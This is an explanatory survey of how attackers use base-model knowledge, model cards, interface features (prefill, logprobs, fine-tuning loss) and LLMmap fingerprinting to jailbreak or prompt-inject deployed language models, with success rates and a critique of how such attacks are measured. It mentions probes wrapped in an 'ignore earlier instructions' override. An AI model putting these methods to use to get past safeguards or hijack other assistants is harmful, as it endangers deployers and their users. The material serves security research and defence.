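# How Knowledge of a System's Documentation and Base Model Aids Attacks on Language Models

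## What an attacker can know about a deployed language model

A large language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Companies build chatbots, coding tools and customer-service assistants on such models, but training one from scratch is expensive, so few do. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice, in which a company takes a model that another developer has released to the public, trains it further for its own purpose and deploys it. Outsiders can therefore study much of the product without using it. They can download the released model, its developer publishes its input format, and manuals describe much of the software around it. Someone who wants to make the product misbehave can start from these materials, and security researchers have tried to measure how much they help.

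### The parts of a deployed system

Suppose an online bicycle shop wants an assistant to answer customers' questions. Its engineers download an open-weight model, meaning one whose numerical parameters (its weights) anyone may copy and run. The developer of this *base model* has already trained it to hold a conversation and to refuse dangerous requests. The engineers then train it on several thousand old support conversations, a step called *fine-tuning*. The fine-tuned version answers in the shop's tone and follows its returns policy.

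The rest is software and text around the model. A *system prompt* contains the shop's standing instructions, such as to be polite and to offer refunds only within thirty days, and goes before whatever the customer writes. A *chat template* is a fixed format with reserved markers that show the model which parts of its input came from the shop and which from the customer. *Tools* let the model look up orders, read product reviews and issue refunds. A *guardrail* is a separate check that blocks inputs and outputs it classifies as breaking a policy. The model and these parts together make up the *deployed system* that customers use.

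MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and several entries describe how an outsider could find this information. *Discover AI Model Family* describes identifying the base model's family from documentation or from the system's responses to carefully built inputs. *Search Open Technical Databases* adds research papers as a source, including those by people who work at the target organisation. Once attackers know which model it is, they can often find research on it, and *Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis* describes them looking next for published work on the weaknesses of common models, with working implementations.

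An attacker can learn about the shop's own additions in other ways. According to MITRE's *Discover LLM System Information*, an attacker may find the system prompt in a configuration file or get the model to reveal it in conversation. The same entry covers characters with a special meaning to the model and keywords that name its functions. MITRE's *System Instruction Keywords* notes that an attacker who knows a function's name can try to get the model to call it.

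| Part | Where an outsider could learn of it | Question about failure it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The engineers' blog posts and papers; answers to test questions | Which inputs already defeat the model that anyone can download? |
| Fine-tuning | Staff publications; differences between the assistant's answers and the base model's | Which of the base model's weaknesses did the extra training leave in place? |
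| System prompt | A readable configuration file; the assistant's own replies | Which rules did the shop write, and which cases did it forget? |
| Chat template | The files that come with the base model | Can a customer's text pass for the shop's? |
| Tools | Help pages, interface references, function names in replies | What could a misled assistant do, and which of the texts it reads can outsiders write? |
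| Guardrail | The vendor's documentation; the wording of blocked replies | What does the check examine, and what does it never see? |

The right-hand column contains only questions. An attacker who knows which model the shop started from knows where to look for a weakness, but that weakness may be gone.

### Who attacks whom

In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the user. A customer of the bicycle shop types something that gets the assistant to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. The attack works against the people who set the rule and anyone the output harms.

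In a *prompt injection*, the attacker takes no part in the conversation but plants instructions in something the model will read. For example, a stranger might post a review of a bicycle lock that includes a sentence addressed to AI assistants. When a customer asks for a summary of the reviews, the assistant follows that sentence as an instruction, to the detriment of the customer or the shop. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The post attributes this to the model making no distinction between data and instructions, since it only predicts the next token in a single stream of text. A token is the unit in which models read and write, either a word or a piece of one.

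The field does not use these terms consistently. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates the two much as above, with the jailbreaker typically being the user. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its mechanism, which is text that overrides a trusted instruction. On that definition, a customer who gets a support bot to recommend a competitor has carried out an injection, though no third party took part. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which presents the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this middle case *direct* prompt injection, in which the main user overrides the deployer's instructions. From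 here on, "prompt injection" without "direct" means the kind that a third party plants.

Documentation is more useful to an attacker who gets no feedback, because they have to predict more in advance. A jailbreaker sees each answer and can try again, but someone who plants text in a review may never see what the assistant did with it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked in that position in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, when they attacked web agents, which are models that browse and act on a user's behalf. They could not see inside these closed products.

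### Access to the target and access to its base

Researchers classify attacks by how much access the attacker has to the target. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the target's weights. The attacker can use them to compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output, and then search automatically for inputs that make the model fail. With *black-box* access, the attacker can send inputs and read the answers, as any customer can. Tan and colleagues add a third category, *no-box* access, in which the attacker receives nothing from the target during the attack, not even a refusal.

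An attacker's access to a model is separate from their knowledge of it, but the labels "white-box" and "black-box" tend to blur the two. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a black-box attacker as one with minimal or no knowledge, with a wide grey area between them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses a definition closer to ordinary circumstances, in which a black-box user can only send prompts but may well know which public family the model belongs to. Black-box access also varies. Some interfaces let users set how random the answers are, and some return the probability of each token along with the text. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* warns of scores that reach users through logs or interface responses even though the system doesn't need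 to show them.

Now suppose the bicycle shop has not launched its assistant yet. Outsiders can't query it, so they have no-box access. But anyone can download the base model from a public page that the shop doesn't control. An attacker who learns which model the shop chose therefore has full white-box access to the base model and no access to the assistant built from it. In Tan and colleagues' threat model, the attacker likewise knows which released model the target was fine-tuned from and has that model's weights, but doesn't know the fine-tuning data or settings. The attacker may also fine-tune copies of the base model on unrelated data to get a range of stand-ins for the target.

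Such a stand-in is called a *surrogate*, or a proxy in MITRE's terminology. According to MITRE's *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts*, a proxy lets an adversary develop attacks that need more access than the adversary has, and test them without contacting the target. David C advises deployers to log failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to refine an attack, and the failures would reveal their attempts. An attacker who does this refining on a downloaded copy leaves nothing in the shop's logs.

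The attacker's surrogate lacks the shop's fine-tuning, system prompt, tools and guardrail. Li and colleagues expect this to make attacks less effective, because attacks prepared on a surrogate work best when it behaves like the target, and an agent has many components that an outsider doesn't know about. A base model that is a very good guide to the fine-tuned model may still be a poor guide to the deployed system.

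The phrase "base model" has two meanings. In the training pipeline that Vassilev and colleagues reproduce, it means the model after the first stage, when it has learned to predict text from the internet. At that point it can't hold a conversation and hasn't been trained to refuse anything. The phrase can also mean whatever model someone starts from when tuning. MITRE's *Model* describes organisations that download a model and tune it on a smaller, private dataset, and the downloaded model may already be a finished chatbot.

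Some of the research makes no sense to a reader who confuses the two senses of "base model". Tan and colleagues write of jailbreaking the "pretrained" model, by which they mean one that its developer has already aligned, or trained to chat and to refuse. A raw text predictor has no refusals to get around. From here on, "base model" means the model that somebody else's fine-tuning started from, whether or not it could already chat. The difference also matters to an attacker. If the bicycle shop had started from a raw predictor and done the refusal training itself, an attacker could download that predictor but couldn't use it to practice getting around the shop's refusals.

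### What a piece of knowledge is worth

An attack that uses knowledge of the base model and succeeds 70% of the time may succeed because of that knowledge, or it may be a good attack even without it. Telling which requires running the same attack on the same targets, with the same budget of queries and computing time, and changing only what the attacker knows. A useful comparison has three conditions: the knowledge is *present* (the attacker prepares on the shop's actual base model), *absent* (the attacker prepares on no model, or on whichever one is available), or *wrong* (the attacker prepares on an unrelated model, believing it is the right one).

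Tests of whether knowing the base model helps an attacker should include an attacker who prepares on the wrong one, though this comparison is easy to leave out. Preparing on any model may beat preparing on none, in which case part of the gain has nothing to do with knowing which one the target uses. Tan and colleagues made this comparison in their first experiment. They ran GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated search that uses a model's gradients to alter a prompt until the model is likely to comply, on several base models. Then they tried the resulting prompts on five fine-tuned versions of each. Prompts from a target's own base model succeeded markedly more often than prompts from an unrelated one. The search method was the same throughout, so the gap comes from the relationship between the target and its base model.

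The usual yardstick is the *attack success rate*, or ASR. For $N$ attack prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a target model $f$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(f(x_i)\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the target's answer to the $i$-th prompt and the judge $J$ returns 1 if that answer counts as a success and 0 if not. The judge may be a person, a search for certain words, or another language model. (A relative of this measure, the transfer success rate or TSR, counts a prompt only if it succeeds both on the model it came from and on the target.)

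The worth of the knowledge is then the distance between two ASRs, and there is more than one way to state a distance. Here are two invented targets:

| Target | ASR without the knowledge | ASR with it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, well defended | 2% | 8% | 6 percentage points | 4.0 |
| B, poorly defended | 60% | 80% | 20 percentage points | 1.3 |

The attacker's knowledge increased the success rate against A by a much larger ratio than against B, but the increase in percentage points was much larger against B. Both measures are valid, but they suit different attackers. For an attacker with a single chance, such as one planted review, the percentage-point increase matters more. If an attacker can make fifty independent attempts, the knowledge raises the chance of at least one success against A from about 64% to about 98%, while success against B is close to certain either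 way. A paper should report the success rates both with and without the knowledge, because "four times as effective" or "six points" alone suits only one of these attackers.

Inside knowledge cannot raise an attack's success rate if the attack already works every time without it. Li and colleagues knew nothing of a web agent's internals, but they placed posts on Reddit that sent it to a fraudulent shop, and the agent gave away details such as card numbers in 10 of 10 trials. The placement of the text did matter, because the attack failed in all 10 trials when they gave the agent the fraudulent address directly.

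Most published comparisons of attacks were not designed to measure how much an attacker's knowledge helps, and other factors, such as the optimiser, may differ too. In Tan and colleagues' survey of methods, the attacks that need neither the target nor a surrogate are mostly manual tricks such as role-play, while many of those that use a surrogate run a gradient search on it. When these two groups are compared, the informed attacker's advantage comes partly from a better search method.

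The number of tries also affects an attack's measured success rate, and it can outweigh every other factor. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize an older comparison of attacks on Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, in which Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG 0.31. The first score came from sampling 392 answers per request and keeping the one that looked most harmful, while the second came from one answer per request. A request that works only once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. They also gave a smaller Llama 2 model 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, fifty times each at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged a success.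 The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge. The models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose answers vary randomly from one try to the next.

Then there is the judge. Its errors enter the ASR directly: if the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measurement is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

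where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates come out at 46% and 60%. That happens if the judge recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures on the first system, against 90% and 30% on the second.

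Using one judge throughout does not remove the problem, because its errors can differ between attacks as well as between systems. Attacks that append strings of nonsense characters may draw more confused answers from the target, and judges are prone to count some of these as successes. Gradient search on a surrogate often produces such strings, so judge error could account for part of the lead held by an attacker who knows the base model.

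The choice of requests can hide a real advantage just as easily as judge error can create the appearance of one. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from the earlier study and found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. If a model answers half the test requests without any attack, the uninformed attacker starts at 50%, and the informed attacker's extra knowledge can make a difference only on the other half.

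## Predicting weaknesses from published documentation

An engineer at the bicycle shop needs to know which languages the base model handles, which options its interface offers and what its developer forbids. Developers publish this information, and an attacker can often use it to guess where the shop's assistant will fail.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2020), a catalogue of attack techniques, classifies this kind of reading as reconnaissance. Its entry *Reconnaissance* defines this as actively or passively gathering information that can support an attack, for instance by helping to tailor it to the models the victim uses. *Search Victim-Owned Websites* covers the company's own pages, which may contain technical details of its AI products and the names and roles of its staff. *Search Open Websites/Domains* adds social media and news sites, where a precise search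 query can reveal which software platform a company uses.

There is less evidence that criminals work this way. MITRE marks the search of technical documentation as "demonstrated", meaning that someone has shown it in research or a controlled environment, but not necessarily that attackers have used it against a real company. The experiments below don't add evidence of criminal use, because researchers ran all of them. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes MITRE's catalogue, lists limiting the public release of information as a mitigation.

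### Cards and policies

A *model card* is a developer's short description of a model, including its intended uses, languages and scores on standard tests. A *system card* is usually longer and describes the developer's safety testing before release, often broken down by type of harm.

An attacker reads model cards for gaps between what the model can do and what the developer has checked. The reasoning goes back to a failure that Wei and colleagues named *mismatched generalisation* in 2023. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) summarises it as safety training that fails to carry over to areas where the model has abilities. If the card for the shop's base model reported fluent conversation in forty languages but refusal tests in only eight, an attacker would start with the other thirty-two. If the card described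 image input but only text-based safety tests, they would try putting the request in a picture.

Li and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker who knows whether a web agent reads a page as HTML code or as an image can design the planted content for that format.

These predictions are guesses until someone tests them. Developers don't publish every test they run, so a model may have been tested for something even if its card lists no score. If a score was weak at release, the developer may have trained the model further since then. The shop has also fine-tuned the model on its own support conversations, perhaps in only two languages, and nobody can tell from the base model's card how that affected refusals in other languages.

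A published account of how a developer trained a model can be more useful to an attacker than the model's scores. The Center for AI Safety trained R2D2, an open-weight model, to withstand GCG. That training taught it to refuse prompts consisting of a harmful request followed by an optimised string of characters. Andriushchenko and colleagues reasoned that a prompt with a different structure might get past it. Their usual template, a set of rules wrapped around the request, succeeded on 8% of requests. A template containing an example of a harmful request with its answer, for the model to imitate, succeeded on 90%. The same template did less well on other models such as Llama 2. Trial and error also contributed, since they could query R2D2 and see which prompts it was sensitive to.

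A *usage policy* lists what customers may not do with a model, and a *behaviour specification* describes how the developer wants the model to answer, often with worked examples of what is and isn't allowed. The simplest thing an attacker can learn from either is which requests need no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that questions about political activities can look forbidden but break no rule.

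An attacker can also look for exceptions in the policy. If the model is allowed to tell locksmiths and novelists how thieves defeat bicycle locks, the attacker will claim to be one or the other. The developer can't easily close that gap, because real locksmiths and novelists ask the same question. But the policy only describes how the developer wants the model to behave, and the trained model follows it approximately. The attacker is looking for requests where the model departs from the policy, and finding them requires seeing how the model answers as well as reading the policy.

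### Supplying the start of the answer

The *interface reference*, the manual programmers use to connect their software to a model, leads to predictions that are easier to test. It lists every option a caller can choose and every value the service returns.

Some of these manuals describe an option called *prefill*. A program normally sends a model a list of messages, each labeled as the user's or the assistant's, ending with one from the user. With prefill, the program adds a final message labeled as the assistant's, and the model continues it as if it had written that text. Programmers use this to make an answer start in a certain data format or skip introductory remarks.

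The option matters to an attacker because safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2024. A model that is going to refuse usually does so straight away, so if someone else has already written an agreeable opening, the point at which it would have refused has passed.

If an interface lets users prefill the start of the model's reply, an opening that sounds like consent should get some answers that the model would otherwise refuse. The attack should fail on interfaces that reject prefills, however vulnerable the model is.

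Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, tested this in *Sockpuppeting* (2026) by trying to make models write malicious code or reveal their system prompts. The test used fourteen attack variants, from plain agreeable openings to invented conversations, with 420 attempts on each model.

| Route to the model | Prefill accepted? | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI | Yes for two models, no for one | Gemini 2.5 Flash 15.7%; Claude 4 Sonnet 8.3%; Claude 4.6 Opus (rejected) 0% |
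| Self-hosted server | Yes | Qwen3-32B 3.3%; Gemma 3 4B 3.1%; Qwen3-30B-instruct 0.7% |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes | GPT-4o 1.4%; GPT-4o-mini 0.5% |
| AWS Bedrock | No | DeepSeek-R1 0%; Llama-3.1-8B 0% |

The second part of the prediction held completely. The first part is harder to judge because Do ran no comparison without the prefill, and some of these requests might have succeeded anyway. Besides supplying an opening, the most effective variants also told the model that it was an unrestricted research assistant or in a debugging mode, and inserted an earlier reply in which it appeared to agree.

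The vendor ran this test itself, and its scanning product checks for the technique tested. Do mentions eleven models but gives results for ten. Some of the successes are also fairly harmless. One was a script that opens a message box, which is the standard demonstration of a common website flaw. In another, the model revealed its real system prompt but also made up internal settings.

The zeros in the table are due to the interfaces, not the models. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, who introduced this version of the technique in 2026, reached 77% on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0% through Amazon's service. GPT-4o accepted prefills through Azure even though OpenAI's own interface blocks them. An attacker therefore needs the documentation for the service they use to reach the model, which may not be the developer's.

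A customer of the bicycle shop would find this attack harder than Do did, because text typed into the chat box is normally marked as the user's. The customer would need direct access to the model's interface, or shop software that forwards messages without checking their sender labels. According to Do, popular programs for running one's own models, such as Ollama and vLLM, accept prefills unless an administrator adds a check.

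Andriushchenko and colleagues had far higher success rates with prefill in 2024. Combined with their prompt template, it reached 100% on all six Claude models they attacked, from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference between 100% and 15.7% doesn't measure two years of progress, because the studies attacked different models and counted successes differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of several attempts worked, with up to a hundred attempts on Claude 2.1, where their judge also produced false positives. In the later study, Do counted each attempt separately. The 420 attempts are consistent with thirty requests tried in fourteen ways each, in which case the 66 successes on Gemini 2.5 Flash could be spread over all thirty requests or confined to five.

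In the 2024 results, Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared prefill with another attack, which used strings they had optimised on GPT-4 against the Claude models. The strings never worked on Claude 3 Opus or Claude 2.1, so the documented prefill feature accounted for all the success on those two models. The strings worked 96% to 100% of the time on the other four, where prefill could add almost nothing.

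Providers have since restricted the feature. Anthropic removed it with Claude 4.6, whose interface returns an error when a request ends with an assistant message, and Bedrock enforces a similar rule. When asked on a public forum to offer prefill, an OpenAI engineer declined because "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". That reply is itself useful documentation of a weakness for anyone who can reach an OpenAI model by another route.

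Bedrock's rule applies only to the last message. In Do's most effective variants, the invented agreement came earlier in the conversation, where a chat interface generally has to allow assistant messages. Do reports no test of the invented agreement without the prefill. The models themselves may become harder to fool. Do cites Africa and colleagues (2026), who found that some newer models, particularly Claude 4.5 Opus, could detect that someone had inserted words into their side of the conversation.

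### Signals that guide a search

Other documented features give the attacker something to measure. Some interfaces return *logprobs*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to possible tokens. OpenAI has offered them since December 2023, and Andriushchenko and colleagues built an attack that uses them. They added a string of 25 tokens to the prompt. At each of up to 10,000 steps, they changed a few of those tokens at random and kept the change if it made the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure".

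On GPT-4 Turbo, their prompt template alone succeeded on 28% of requests, and adding the search raised this to 96%. On GPT-4o, the standard template failed every time and the search barely helped, but a template rewritten for that model succeeded on 72% of requests, and on 100% with the search. The search couldn't run on Claude models because they returned no logprobs, so Andriushchenko and colleagues used transferred strings and prefill instead. An attacker who used the same method on every provider's models would have failed against one family or the other.

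OpenAI's interface has an option called *logit bias* that lets a caller make a chosen token more or less likely. Earlier attacks used it to work out the probabilities of tokens that the interface would not otherwise have reported. OpenAI had already stopped those attacks by changing the option so that it no longer affected the reported values, but the interface still returned the twenty most likely tokens.

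Researchers disagree about whether twenty tokens are enough. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, consider the list too short to guide a search effectively. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not find the limit a serious obstacle, because they could word the prompt so that "Sure" appeared among the twenty. They probably disagree because their attacks have different requirements. A jailbreak may only need the answer to start agreeably, but Labunets and colleagues were building prompt injections and wanted the model to produce an entire output of their choosing.

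They found a better signal in Google's fine-tuning service, which let customers fine-tune Gemini models without giving them the weights. A customer uploaded pairs of inputs and desired outputs and set the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step changes the model. For each step, the service returned a *loss*, a number that gets smaller as the model comes closer to producing the desired output. An honest customer uses the loss to check whether training is working.

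Labunets and colleagues set the learning rate so low that training left the model practically unchanged. The loss then measured how close the existing model already was to giving a particular output. An attacker could pair an input containing a draft injection with the output they wanted, and the service would score the draft. In their notation, the attacker looks for

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{x}\ \text{TrainingLoss}\big(x_{\text{trusted}} \,\|\, x,\; y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

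where $x_{\text{trusted}}$ is the legitimate part of the prompt, $x$ is the text the attacker controls, $\|$ joins the two, and $y_{\text{target}}$ is the output the attacker wants. All of this happens on the attacker's own account. Only the finished text goes into the web page or email that a victim's assistant will read.

Google's documentation described the options but left out how the service calculated the loss. Labunets and colleagues compared it with the average logprobs that another Google service reported for the same answers, and arrived at the approximation

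$$\text{TrainingLoss}(Y \mid X) = K(X) + l \cdot \text{AvgLogprobs}(Y \mid X)$$

where $X$ is the input, $Y$ is an output of $l$ tokens, and AvgLogprobs carries a minus sign, so that lower means more likely. They never found out what $K$ was, only that it depended on the input. Since the input is the very thing the attacker keeps changing, $K$ adds noise to the comparison between drafts. For long outputs the other term swamps it. For short ones the ranking was imperfect but still usable: when they ranked ten drafts by loss, the winner was usually among the best few by true probability.

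The service also shuffled the training examples, so a customer couldn't tell which loss belonged to which input. But it shuffled every job of a given size in the same way. Labunets and colleagues uploaded one prompt many times with increasingly garbled versions of the correct answer. Since the losses should have risen with the garbling, they could work out the shuffle from the order in which the losses came back, with about 7–8% of positions wrong.

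The attack was tested on forty injections from PurpleLlama, a Meta benchmark. The search adjusted twenty tokens on either side of each injection, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer gave no sign of anything odd. Each injection required ninety fine-tuning jobs, which took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. All the attacks together cost less than ten dollars because Google didn't charge for fine-tuning.

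| Attack | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Search guided by random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Search guided by the loss | 82.0% | 65.3% |

The random-number search is a good control because it differs from the real attack only in using random numbers instead of the loss. It gained 16 to 19 points over the original injections, probably because both searches kept the best of 45 versions, and some of that many will do better by luck. Using the loss added about 21 more points, but this advantage didn't carry over to every model. When Labunets and colleagues tried the injections made on Gemini 1.5 Flash against the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the guided ones succeeded 89.0% of the time and the random ones 85.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

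Success also varied with the type of harm. Injections that sent the user to a fake password-reset page worked only about 10% of the time on 1.5 Flash and 20% on 1.0 Pro, and Labunets and colleagues suspect that Google had trained the models to resist phishing. The other categories, such as misleading summaries, all exceeded 60%, except that code injections did less well on 1.5 Flash. A developer can name phishing in a policy and train against it, but a wrong summary of a bicycle lock's reviews is much harder to forbid because whether it is wrong depends on the reviews.

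A low score in a developer's report may only mean that one kind of attack failed. A reader of Google's report on Gemini 1.5 would have expected little from optimised injections. According to Labunets and colleagues, Google's testers had internal access and used 15 million queries, and their automated search had success rates between 0% and 9%. But the testers were looking for universal strings that would make the model disclose sensitive information, whereas Labunets and colleagues optimised each injection separately.

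Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem in November 2024, and in April 2025 Google raised the minimum learning rate from about $10^{-45}$ to $10^{-3}$. It also made the service process at least four examples at a time, so that a customer could no longer match a loss to a single input. OpenAI had begun enforcing a higher minimum learning rate around January 2025. Labunets and colleagues had not reported the problem to OpenAI and don't know why it made the change. They doubt that such limits are a general remedy, because honest customers sometimes need low learning rates too.

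### How much the reading itself is worth

Several groups of researchers have turned a documented feature into a working attack, which is good evidence that documentation can help an attacker predict weaknesses. These experiments don't show how much it helps, because none compared an attacker who had the documentation with one who didn't. The random-number control of Labunets and colleagues measures how useful the loss is to an attacker who already knows how to get it. Do's results show the effect of a provider removing a feature, not the effect of an attacker being unaware of it.

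Documentation can't help much with some features. An attacker can find out without it whether an interface accepts prefills by sending one request, and Bedrock's error message even includes the rule. An attacker is less likely to discover the fine-tuning attack by accident, because the idea only makes sense to someone who knows that the service returns a loss and accepts extremely small learning rates. Documentation is probably most useful for obscure features like these, and for attackers who can make only a few failed attempts.

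A proper test would use the same three conditions as for the base model, in which one group of attackers reads the system's documentation, one reads nothing and one reads about an unrelated system. The target would have to be fairly resistant, unlike the web agents that Li and colleagues attacked. The planted posts that worked best on those agents were the simplest ones, which had no images and hardly any justification.

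It would also be hard to keep the uninformed group uninformed. Trend Micro's scanner now includes the prefill attack, so anyone who runs it benefits from the manual without reading it. If the attackers were language models, their training data might have included the public documentation. The researchers would need a system whose documentation nobody had published yet.

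## Identifying the base model behind an application

To read about the shop's base model or download a copy, an attacker must first identify it. Tan and colleagues assume in their threat model that the attacker already knows which model it is. Many deployers never name their model because they want to protect a business secret, make attacks harder or change models often. An outsider then has to identify the model from the application's behavior, which researchers call *fingerprinting*. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes a fingerprint, which comes from a model's own characteristics, from a watermark, which someone usually adds on purpose.

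### Asking the model its name

Asking an application "what model are you?" is an obvious but unreliable way to identify its base model. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) tried questions like this on 42 models and found that only a few gave the right name, usually just the family's. Only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave its exact version. Others gave the name of a competitor's product. OpenChat 3.5 gave its name as ChatGPT, and the smallest of Microsoft's Phi-3 models gave its name as GPT-4. Pasquini and colleagues attribute most of these errors to training on text generated by other companies' models, typically OpenAI's. The deployer can also put a false name in the system prompt.

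Repeated questioning doesn't help much. In *Invisible Traces*, Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025) had one model keep questioning the target while a second model scored the replies. The name they extracted from the final answer was right 31.6% of the time.

A consistently wrong answer can still help identify a model. The small Phi-3 model answered "GPT-4", while the larger ones correctly said they were Phi, so the wrong answer helps distinguish it from them. Google's Gemma models refused the question in a sentence that no other model used. Pasquini and colleagues' tool, LLMmap, looks for such patterns.

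### How LLMmap works

The first step is to choose the questions, or *probes*. A good probe draws different answers from different models but much the same answer from one model however a deployer has set it up. If $d$ measures how far apart two answers are, the ideal probe $q$ makes the first of these quantities large and the second small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v, v'}\big[d(\text{LLM}_v(q),\, \text{LLM}_{v'}(q))\big] \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s, s'}\big[d(s(\text{LLM}_v(q)),\, s'(\text{LLM}_v(q)))\big]$$

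Here $v$ and $v'$ are two model versions, and $s$ and $s'$ are two set-ups of the same version, each with its own system prompt and sampling settings. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such pairs.

Pasquini and colleagues chose the probes by testing about fifty candidates, some handwritten and some generated by ChatGPT. They started with the one that identified models best, then repeatedly added whichever remaining candidate improved accuracy most, until they had eight. Some probes that did poorly alone were useful in combination.

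One of the final eight probes is an openly dangerous request. Models word their refusals differently, and a system prompt about bicycles does little to change the wording. Two probes ask about the size of the training data and its cut-off date, because models tend to make up distinctive answers. One greets the model in a mixture of languages, and one asks whether a statement about climate change is true. The remaining three, two of which ask about the model's identity, are wrapped in an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. For one question, this wrapping raised accuracy by 4%.

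The second step is to collect answers from models whose identity is known. For each of the 42 models, Pasquini and colleagues simulated 75 applications with different sampling settings and system prompts. About a fifth of the set-ups also gave the model retrieved documents or told it to reason step by step. The researchers tested on a separate set of applications that shared no system prompts with the first.

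Next, an off-the-shelf language tool turns each probe and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers that reflects its meaning. A small neural network of about 30 megabytes then combines the eight probe-answer pairs into one list of 384 numbers, called the model's *signature*.

There are two ways to get from a signature to a name. In the *closed-set* version, a final layer of the network picks one of the 42 models. It can't name any other model. In the *open-set* version, the network learns to give two applications similar signatures if they run on the same model and different ones if they don't. The tool then compares the target's signature $u$ with a database of stored signatures $s_i$ and picks the model with the highest cosine similarity,

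$$\cos(u, s_i) = \frac{u \cdot s_i}{\|u\|\,\|s_i\|}$$

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. To add a newly released model, someone runs the probes on it in several set-ups and stores the average signature. The network needs no retraining.

| Test, with all eight probes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Closed set, 42 models | 95.3% |
| Open set, target used in training | 91.1% |
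| Open set, target left out of training but added to the database | 81.3% |
| Open set, ten newer models added to the database | 81.7% |
| Deciding whether the target is in the database at all | 82.3% |

Random guessing would be right 2.4% of the time among 42 models and half the time in the last row. The third and fourth rows are closest to normal use, because new models keep coming out and users would add them to an existing tool.

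Three of the probes were enough for about 90% accuracy in the closed-set test. Pasquini and colleagues also reached about 90% with thirty ordinary requests, such as asking for a film recommendation, after retraining the classifier on the answers. A patient attacker could therefore fingerprint the shop's assistant without sending anything that looks odd in its logs.

They also demonstrated a single attack that used this identification, against a chat application running on their own computers. LLMmap's best match was the correct model, Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct. They then used a downloaded copy of the model to prepare a prompt injection, which worked.

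### Fewer probes, or none

Choosing probes by hand and adding them one at a time may miss the best combination. Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. The program chose three probes from a pool of fifty, using a reward that depended on how well an LLMmap classifier did with each set and how few probes the set contained.

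These three probes identified the model in 169 of 180 attempts (93.9%), compared with 148 (82.2%) for three drawn at random from the same pool. Eight of the 21 extra successes came from one small model, SmolLM2. Kurian and colleagues had only nine candidate models and varied the sampling settings but not the system prompt, so the result doesn't show that the program chose better probes than Pasquini and colleagues, whose first three reached 90% with 42 candidates.

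Bhardwaj and Mishra considered an outsider who can read an application's output but can't choose its input. They trained a passive classifier on ordinary answers from eight model families and combined its estimate with LLMmap's. With ten rounds of evidence, the passive classifier was right 79.4% of the time, LLMmap 74.4%, and the two together 86.5%. These totals need some caution because the passive classifier scores at least 84% on each family, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. Either the totals count something stricter than the family or there is an error.

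LLMmap scored 74.4% in Bhardwaj and Mishra's test, down from 95.3% in the test by its creators, Pasquini and colleagues. Bhardwaj and Mishra wrote sixty new system prompts for their simulated applications, which may explain part of the drop, though the target models also differed. The system prompts that Pasquini and colleagues give as examples are only a few sentences long, so their result is weak evidence about an application with pages of instructions. Bhardwaj and Mishra also point out that some applications send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model. Eight probes might then reach two different models, and the combined signature might match neither.

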